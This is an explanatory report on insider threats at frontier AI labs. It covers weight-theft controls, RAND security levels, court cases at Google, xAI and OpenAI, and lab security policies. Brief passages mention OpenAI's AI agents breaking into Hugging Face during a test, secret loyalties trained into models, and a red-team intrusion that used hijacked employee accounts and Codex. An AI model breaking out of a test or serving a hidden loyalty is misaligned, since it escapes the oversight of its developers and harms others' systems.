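# Insider threats and security at frontier AI labs during an intelligence explosion

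## What is an insider threat at a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to such a company will use that access in a way that harms the company or the public, knowingly or not. Examples include a researcher who sells a trained model to a foreign government and an engineer who leaves a password in a public file.

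*Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes vendors, repair staff and people who left years ago. CISA's general definition of an insider threat counts only harm to the organisation itself, which is too narrow for an AI company. An employee could use a powerful model to help build a weapon, or an executive could use one in a way that profits the company but harms outsiders.

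Insiders also have access to models that nobody else can use. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says it used internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some insiders may also have access to an unrestricted (also called helpful-only) model, which the company trained to help with any request, without the refusals of the public version.

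An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next and progress accelerates sharply. Internally deployed models would then be doing the company's central work, and anyone who could alter them would also influence later models.

### Who the insiders are

Some insiders intend harm for personal reasons. CISA describes people who want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal, and others who take company secrets in the mistaken hope of advancing their careers.

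Other insiders act for someone outside the lab. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed some thirty experts about protecting AI models from theft, lists bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs as ways to gain an insider's help. Recruiters can hide who they work for and why. For example, they can approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast with a scheme that supposedly slows it down. Coercion can start with a small favour, such as copying one file, which the recruiter then threatens to report. One of RAND's examples is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Her opposition to US policy in Central America had made her open to recruitment.

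Insiders can also cause harm through carelessness. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people ignore a rule they know (they hold a secure door open for whoever is behind them), from accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a mistyped address. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent. Unpublished AI research methods are especially exposed to unintentional leaks. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the 2024 work, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted twenty experts, who ranked leaks through people as their highest concern. Such leaks include researchers giving things away in casual conversation or a conference talk.

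All these people can look alike in a log, where each may appear only as a valid account opening a file. This is one reason companies do better to limit what an account can do than to guess its owner's motives.

What an insider knows and can obtain depends on their position. A researcher knows the methods and works with the models every day. A systems administrator may know little about training but holds administrative permissions, which are rights on a computer system to change settings, grant access, or read and alter what ordinary users cannot. A security officer reads the logs and knows where traps such as honeypots are set. (A honeypot might be a fake copy of a model on a server that no employee has reason to visit. RAND recommends honeypots but notes that many experts think they are ineffective.) An executive may hold few technical rights but still obtain a great deal by asking, because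 the people who hold those rights depend on the executive for their jobs.

### What an insider could take, and what an insider could change

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A stolen copy is worth having because weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cites figures from 2024 of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

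Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and design knowledge that make training or running models more effective. Someone who steals them can improve every model they train afterwards, if they have the computers, data and engineers to do so, whereas stealing weights gives them one working model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

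An insider could also take plans: what the company will train next, where it will build, whom it is negotiating with.

Insiders can also alter a company's models and systems. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could poison the data used to train the company's next model, corrupt the training code, or tamper with the tests used to evaluate the model. Smaller changes can matter too. Many products put standing instructions before each user's request, and an insider who edits them changes the model's behaviour immediately, without any training. Editing the monitoring settings doesn't change the model, but it hides what happens next. The most serious alteration is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that someone has deliberately trained into an AI system.

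Security engineers call protection against theft confidentiality and protection against alteration integrity. The defences differ because a thief has to get data out. Model weights are often a terabyte or more, so a company can let researchers work with them on a machine that releases data only slowly. RAND suggests, for example, a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one thief would need more than eighty years to remove a one-terabyte model. But a hundred people, the most that RAND would allow this kind of access, could do it together in ten months, so the company also needs to cap total output. One cap that RAND offers is one per cent of the size of the weights per year. Because a compressed or partial copy may still work well, RAND advises setting limits as though the model were at least ten times smaller.

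None of this protects algorithmic secrets, which an insider can pass on in conversation. It doesn't prevent alteration either, because an insider can alter software or training data without taking anything out of the building. To guard against alteration, the company needs a second person to read each change before it takes effect, a record of where the training data came from, and a trusted reference copy of its software, called a gold image, to compare with the version that is running. RAND recommends a gold image for the software that protects the weights, and notes that a company could extend the method to the rest of its systems.

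Recovery also differs, because nobody can recall a stolen copy, but a company can undo an alteration if someone notices it and a clean version survives. Alterations are hard to notice, though, and Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of AI research could compound over time, as altered models help to produce later ones.

### A request to copy a checkpoint

The main controls are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a researcher wants to copy a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights, from the cluster where the company trained it to another cluster with free machines. This is an ordinary request, but it would also make good cover for a theft.

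At a company with modest security, she might simply do it. At the second of RAND's five security levels, researchers may copy weights to a separate server for their own use, as long as the company applies its rules to every copy or regularly searches its network for stray copies. At the third level, no employee can make an extra copy alone.

The first obstacle she meets there is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its current task needs. Her work requires running the model, so she can send it inputs and receive outputs through an approved interface, but she cannot read the file that holds the weights. RAND proposes allowing no more than twenty people to make copies. Everyone's access lapses unless someone renews it.

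So she has to ask, and the lab handles her request through separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. The researcher explains why she needs the copy, other people decide whether she gets it, one of the twenty carries out the transfer, and a security officer who took no part in these steps checks the record afterwards.

Under multi-party authorization, a system runs an action only after two or more people approve it. RAND asks for several approvals each time someone copies full weights, including one from a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, which must stay inside the company's access controls. Security staff also review the request before any copying begins.

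An administrator in a hurry can skip the second approval if it is only a custom and software doesn't enforce it. Software enforcement can also be bypassed, and RAND's advice on changes to security-relevant code warns about buttons that force a change through and about people who reach files directly instead of going through the standard tools. Administrative permissions are the weak point, because an administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add a friend, or a second account of their own, and the software will then accept the two approvals as genuine. Changes to the list therefore need the same double approval as the copy itself.

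A useful record of the copy lists the researcher and her reason, the approvers, the exact checkpoint, the destination, the number of copies and the time. It should sit in a tamper-evident log, which nobody can change or delete without leaving a trace. Such logs commonly store with each entry a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches what follows. RAND's second security level calls for a log that people can add to but not edit. Its fourth calls for hardware to enforce this, for example through a one-way link into a separate network. Such a log would not have stopped a dishonest copy, but an investigator with access to it could find out whom to question.

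Now suppose the checkpoint belongs to a project that most of the company does not know about. Compartmentalisation means limiting knowledge of a project to people formally admitted to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, because fewer people can leak a secret when fewer know it. It also means that the people approving the request must either belong to the project or sign for something they cannot examine.

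### RAND's five security levels

The levels in this example come from RAND's scale of how capable an attacker a system can withstand, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a rough budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these classes for algorithmic secrets.

| Level | What the system should withstand, in the original wording | Rough scale of one such operation |
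|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "amateur attempts" | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | "most professional opportunistic efforts by attackers that execute moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means but significant access |
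| SL4 | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | "most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the levels below it. A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so, and in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The scale is based on the judgement of experts, who agreed mostly about the lower levels. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

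SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company could fully meet SL2 and have no particular defence against its own staff. SL3 adds the limits on copying and an insider threat programme, with background checks for all employees and new screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND bases the programme partly on the federal Insider Threat Mitigation Guide. A revised edition of the guide, with new guidance on AI and remote work, appeared on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

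SL3 covers less than it may seem to. The levels concern theft, and RAND places the integrity of models outside its scope, so a company that reaches SL3 may still be vulnerable to an employee who alters training data. The insider considered at SL3 also works without a state's help. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits and equips belongs under SL4 or SL5, because each class of attacker includes the abilities of those below it.

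Senior insiders fit the scale less well. RAND considers insiders as high as a senior member of the research team, but its SL3 rule for copying weights relies on a senior executive as one of the approvers, so an insider in that role would already have one of the approvals. At SL4, RAND adds clear instructions to all employees for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

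## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Few cases are public, and only one has been proven in court. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, faces trial over a hidden recorder and has pleaded not guilty. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and has also admitted that someone inside the company changed its chatbot's instructions without permission.

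### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

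The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They did not include a trained model, but they would have helped someone build the computers to train one. Reports of the amount vary because they use figures from different stages of the case, some in files and some in pages. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives more than 500 files from the first indictment, more than 1,000 from the second, and the two thousand pages from the trial.

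Ding seems to have wanted his own company. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese firm, and by early 2023 he was setting up a second firm, Zhisuan, as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about his connection to either firm. The indictment dates his first upload to 21 May 2022, before any of this, so his intentions at that point are less clear than his later actions.

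Google found Linwei Ding's uploads about nineteen months after the first one, although the evidence had been in its records the whole time. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed a smaller, separate upload in early December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. Staff searched the history of his network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads.

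In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown he sold anything, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand. Some later news reports mention the January verdict without the reversal, so readers may still see Ding described as a convicted spy for China.

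On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

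At sentencing, the judge described the theft as systematic and brazen. In the August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for Google, because it means a disorganised thief could copy files for about a year without anyone stopping him.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

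Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it follows standing instructions. On 14 May 2025, it began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, including users who had asked about something else.

xAI explained this in a statement on X the next day. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had got round the existing review process for such edits. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a monitoring team working around the clock.

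A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that xAI had reversed it.

These are the company's own accounts, and nobody outside has checked them. xAI did not name the person behind the May change or give a motive, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a junior engineer or somebody with the authority to overrule the reviewers. There is also no public sign of a legal case. xAI had a review rule in May, but one person could still release a change to the public without review, which can happen when software does not enforce a second approval.

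The damage was small and easy to undo, partly because the edit was so clumsy. Users saw the result within hours.

### Xuechen Li and the move to a competitor

xAI sued Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. He had been one of its early engineers and had worked on training Grok. In its complaint, xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal device in July, at about the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and after he had sold some $7 million of xAI stock. The company says it discovered the copying in August, in a review of security logs after he had resigned, and that Li admitted taking files when its lawyers met him. In early September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

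That was an emergency order, which a judge can issue before anyone has tested the evidence. It doesn't establish that Li stole anything or that OpenAI received stolen material.

Claims like this are becoming routine. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over employees who allegedly took confidential files to new jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury has also indicted three other engineers over alleged thefts from Google and other companies, and that some of the data allegedly went to Iran. Departing researchers inevitably take a lot of knowledge with them, but a lawsuit is only practical when there are copied files to point to.

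### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national with permanent residency in the US, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where company leaders discussed unpublished research, product plans and government business. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed the recorder about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

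The conference room had no camera, but other cameras in the building had filmed the employee nearby about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it recorded him entering and checking behind the television (KSAT, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

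Prosecutors also rely on his searches, and say he asked an internal productivity tool where the company's leaders met. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, a court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An assistant that can search a company's documents helps an insider find information faster, but it can also leave investigators a record of what he searched for.

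OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to him, and that it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated". Prosecutors identified it as a small circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

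His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had charged Alfozan under a federal recording statute, not as a foreign agent. He also said Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia before these events; prosecutors stress that the tickets for him and his family were one-way. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* reports that the 27 October indictment included only the recording charge, not trade-secret theft or espionage.

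OpenAI had recovered no files from the recorder itself, but in a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on the former engineer's personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. Prosecutors also reported a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company, and said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports these details and his denial that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Three days before the filing, his lawyer had written that he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone.

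The defence had also told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that on 24 November a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the next day for an order returning him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. No jury has heard this evidence, but if the November filing is right, somebody was recording at OpenAI for weeks before anyone looked behind the television.

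### The Twitter precedent and what companies teach their staff

In a proven case of Saudi recruitment in Silicon Valley, Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo passed on information in 2014 and 2015 about critics of the Saudi government. He managed the company's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and could look up private details of user accounts. Prosecutors told the jury that he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars in exchange, according to Mint. The jury found him guilty in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison; he appealed. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have described contacts with Saudi officials but have so far not charged any exchange of information for money.

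Abouammo had left Twitter more than four years before his arrest in 2019. In the same case, prosecutors charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who had more access to Twitter's data than Abouammo. They accused him of looking up thousands of accounts. He flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and so never stood trial.

AI companies now train employees to expect approaches from spies. According to Mint, OpenAI has told its staff about a spy who befriended an employee at a San Francisco playground, turning up regularly with a child and asking about work. Other warnings cover offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and seduction. Staff learn not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

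This is sensible advice for an employee who wants to keep secrets. It would have done little to stop Ding, who was looking for investors himself, and it wouldn't help a company identify employees who have already said yes. Training might still help if it makes colleagues more willing to report something odd, but OpenAI has published no results that show whether it does.

### How the cases came to light

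| Case | Access | What the person took or changed | What led to discovery | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | Private account data | Details of Saudi critics | Not clear from the public record | Over four years from leaving Twitter to arrest | Jury convicted him in 2022; 42 months |
| Ding, Google | Designs for AI data centres | Over 2,000 pages with trade secrets | News of his pitch in Beijing, then a search of old records | About 19 months from the first upload | Theft convictions stand; espionage convictions thrown out; appeal pending |
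| Unnamed person, xAI (May 2025) | Grok's instructions | An order to give a set political response | Users saw odd replies | Hours | xAI's account only; no known legal case |
| Li, xAI | Work on training Grok | Confidential files (alleged) | Log review after he resigned, by xAI's account | Weeks | Civil suit; temporary order in 2025 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer's access; none to the room | Recordings of meetings (alleged) | Staff found the device | Two days from installation; weeks if the November filing is right | Pleaded not guilty to a recording charge |

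In most of these cases, people rather than automated monitoring first raised the alarm about the main conduct. A report from Beijing exposed Ding, the public exposed the change to Grok, and at OpenAI somebody found an object. Logs were more useful afterwards, when an investigator already had a name to search for. Li's case is a partial exception if xAI's account is accurate, and so is the small upload that Google noticed in December 2023. But Google accepted Ding's explanation for that upload, which gave him a few more weeks.

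Resignations also often prompt companies to look for copying. Google and xAI both uncovered large-scale copying around the time the engineer responsible left. A departure gives a company an obvious reason to check, which it doesn't have when an insider stays in the job.

Controls on copying files would also miss the kind of theft alleged against Alfozan, because recorded speech need not pass through the company's network.

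### Model weights and the cases nobody hears about

There appears to be no publicly known case of an employee stealing the weights of a frontier model. The nearest incidents involve people outside the company who had permission to use the weights. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online while Meta was sharing it only with approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, CEO of the French company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Both could count as insider incidents under CISA's broad definition. They became public because the leakers published the files, whereas a buyer or a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret.

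Known cases undercount real ones for several reasons, the first being that many incidents are hard to notice. Knowledge carried out in a person's head leaves no record, and logs rarely show why someone opened a file. Anyone with an X account could see the alterations to Grok, but if a model were used only by employees, they would have to spot any changes themselves.

The company must then decide to tell someone. It can instead dismiss the person quietly to avoid embarrassment, which matters more when a stock market listing is near. It may also fear that a trial would draw attention to the secrets it wants to protect. An insider case is at least as easy to keep private as a breach by an outsider. When an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, the company told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later.

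Prosecutors narrow the set of cases further, because they need a suspect within reach and charge what they think they can prove. Counting only espionage convictions would now leave out Ding, and counting only trade-secret charges would leave out Alfozan.

Nobody knows how many cases remain hidden. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He offered no data for the figure, and his business benefits if clients believe it. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, since people who made mistakes or left traces on company systems are more likely to be caught. None of the people identified above was a senior executive. Executives may seldom misuse their access, or employees may be reluctant to report their own bosses.

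## How well do the labs guard against their own staff?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies for protecting their model weights. The companies promise the least protection against the employees who could steal weights most easily, and they focus more on weights than on algorithmic secrets. In 2026, two small security firms showed how much a single break-in could expose. One took over OpenAI employees' accounts and used them to get into the company's internal code. The other reached messages in which Anthropic staff discussed its advanced models. Neither firm appears to have reached any weights.

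### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. These levels are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to protect model weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not against a state that targets Anthropic specifically.

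For employees, the standard covers what Anthropic calls basic insider risk, which comes from people with no access, lasting or temporary, to the systems that process model weights. It excludes people who have that access, whom Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. "Sophisticated" is misleading because it describes a person's access, not their skill, so a new engineer who can log in to those systems would count.

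The standard covered employees in general until Anthropic narrowed it on 14 May 2025, eight days before putting it into force. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people could get such access. He also doubted that a company could leave these people out of the standard and still stop criminals from stealing the weights, because criminals often take over an employee's account and would then have that employee's access.

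Despite the exclusion, Anthropic has some defences against these employees. When it activated ASL-3, it announced that access to the weights would need approval from two people, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Both measures would hinder a sophisticated insider, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they would be enough.

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and published it as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier lab should do. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as keeping the ASL-3 protections and requiring security against insider threats. He also notes that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and that it names RAND's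 Security Level 4 (SL4).

That recommendation goes further than RAND's SL3 rules, which rely on a senior executive as an approver. But it is a recommendation to the industry, and Zvi finds it unclear how hard Anthropic will try to meet it if competitors do not. He also points out that the company can change the policy at any time, and he treats the document as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

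Anthropic also keeps a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to Blockchain News, one goal is to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for insider threats. Such a system might have exposed Linwei Ding's uploads at Google much sooner. The roadmap also includes ambitious "moonshot" research projects on information security, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had started. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic has completed one goal, an automated system that looks for ways round the safeguards against biological weapons, but this addresses misuse by customers rather than theft by staff.

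Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of the company's risk reports. The Trust must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 (2026) of the policy, effective 8 July, includes procedures for choosing these reviewers and giving them access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security and reviews of code changes among the measures that could block harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The same measures would hinder a human thief or saboteur. Anthropic also argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This is the risk closest to a secret loyalty, because someone would have to build the misalignment into the model. For now, the low rating is Anthropic's own assessment.

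### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The revised version sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, when only people and AI systems inside the company can use it.

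Two events in the summer of 2026 strained the framework. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve, and that security standards have to stay ahead of those risks.

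OpenAI paused some of its work and introduced new controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists these as sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI adopted these controls to contain AI agents, but they would also hinder some employees, because it is harder to take files from a machine without internet access. They would do little to stop an employee who maintains the sandbox.

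OpenAI has publicly described its safeguards against staff in more general terms. In November, a spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The discovery of the hidden recorder partly supports her claim, but less so if prosecutors are right that Abdulrahman Alfozan had been recording for weeks.

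Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale for its security recommendations. The September 2025 version recommends protection at roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, at SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and at SL4 for models that could automate it. The higher levels for AI research make sense here, because a thief could use a stolen model of that kind to build better ones.

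Google's framework recommends SL2 for a model with dangerous biological knowledge. SL2 does not cover insiders, so Google could follow this recommendation without adding any protection against its own staff, though it may well do more in practice. The framework also concentrates on model weights, whereas Ding took designs for chips and data centres.

### Outside judgements of the policies

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, and regulators in California and elsewhere now build on them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

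These scores measure what companies have written down, which is only loosely related to how secure they are. A company with strict controls and a vague policy would score badly. Low scores still matter for insider risk, because an executive can easily reinterpret a vague promise when it becomes inconvenient.

Opinions differ on whether Anthropic's rewrite made this worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The first point is persuasive on security in general, since a company that claims to withstand the strongest states when nobody can gives its staff and the public false confidence. It is less persuasive on insider threats, because a single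 company can require two approvals for copying its weights whatever its competitors do.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that Anthropic probably did not meet the ASL-3 standard at all. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, but its models also run in data centres that belong to other companies, such as Amazon and Google, whose staff can physically reach the machines. Habryka thought Anthropic probably could not stop one of those companies if it set out to steal the weights.

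Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. His answer rules out a formal exemption for the cloud, but it doesn't show that the protections would work against people who control the building. Habryka had no inside knowledge of the safeguards and was inferring their weakness from how hard the problem is. Outsiders can't settle whether the safeguards would work without seeing the arrangements. The question matters here because a cloud company's technicians are insiders under CISA's definition, and Anthropic can't hire or dismiss them.

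### What the break-ins revealed

An outsider who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that account allows, so such attacks can show how much access a single insider has.

A hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took details about the GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. OpenAI responded that the hacker had reached only Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company. That means every employee could already read whatever the hacker took.

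OpenAI's code had a similar problem. The company stored most of it in a single shared repository. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see the details behind many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Such broad access violates the principle of least privilege. For algorithmic secrets, it may matter more than weak security around the weights, because training code records many of the methods competitors want.

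The size of the repository once offered some protection, because a thief would have had to search through dense, complicated code for the valuable parts. An AI agent can now do that search. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub.

OpenAI disputes how serious this is. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. The company and one of the five sources also say it has restricted access to sensitive work. These replies are compatible with the employees' complaint, because an engineer can still learn a lot about a project she doesn't work on from a repository that holds no weights.

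Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools for their own work, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. OpenAI had not reviewed these tools regularly, though it says it now does. The sources worried mainly about outside attacks, but an employee could have deliberately weakened a sandbox and passed off the edit as ordinary work.

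*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They started from OpenAI's public help forum and used a flaw in the company's login system to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees. One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code, so that account could reach the code.

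The researchers used Codex to open a harmless pull request in the monorepo, to prove they had reached it, and then stopped. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it takes effect. The whole attempt took less than 72 hours. The researchers believe they could have gone much further, because employees can also connect these accounts to Slack and email.

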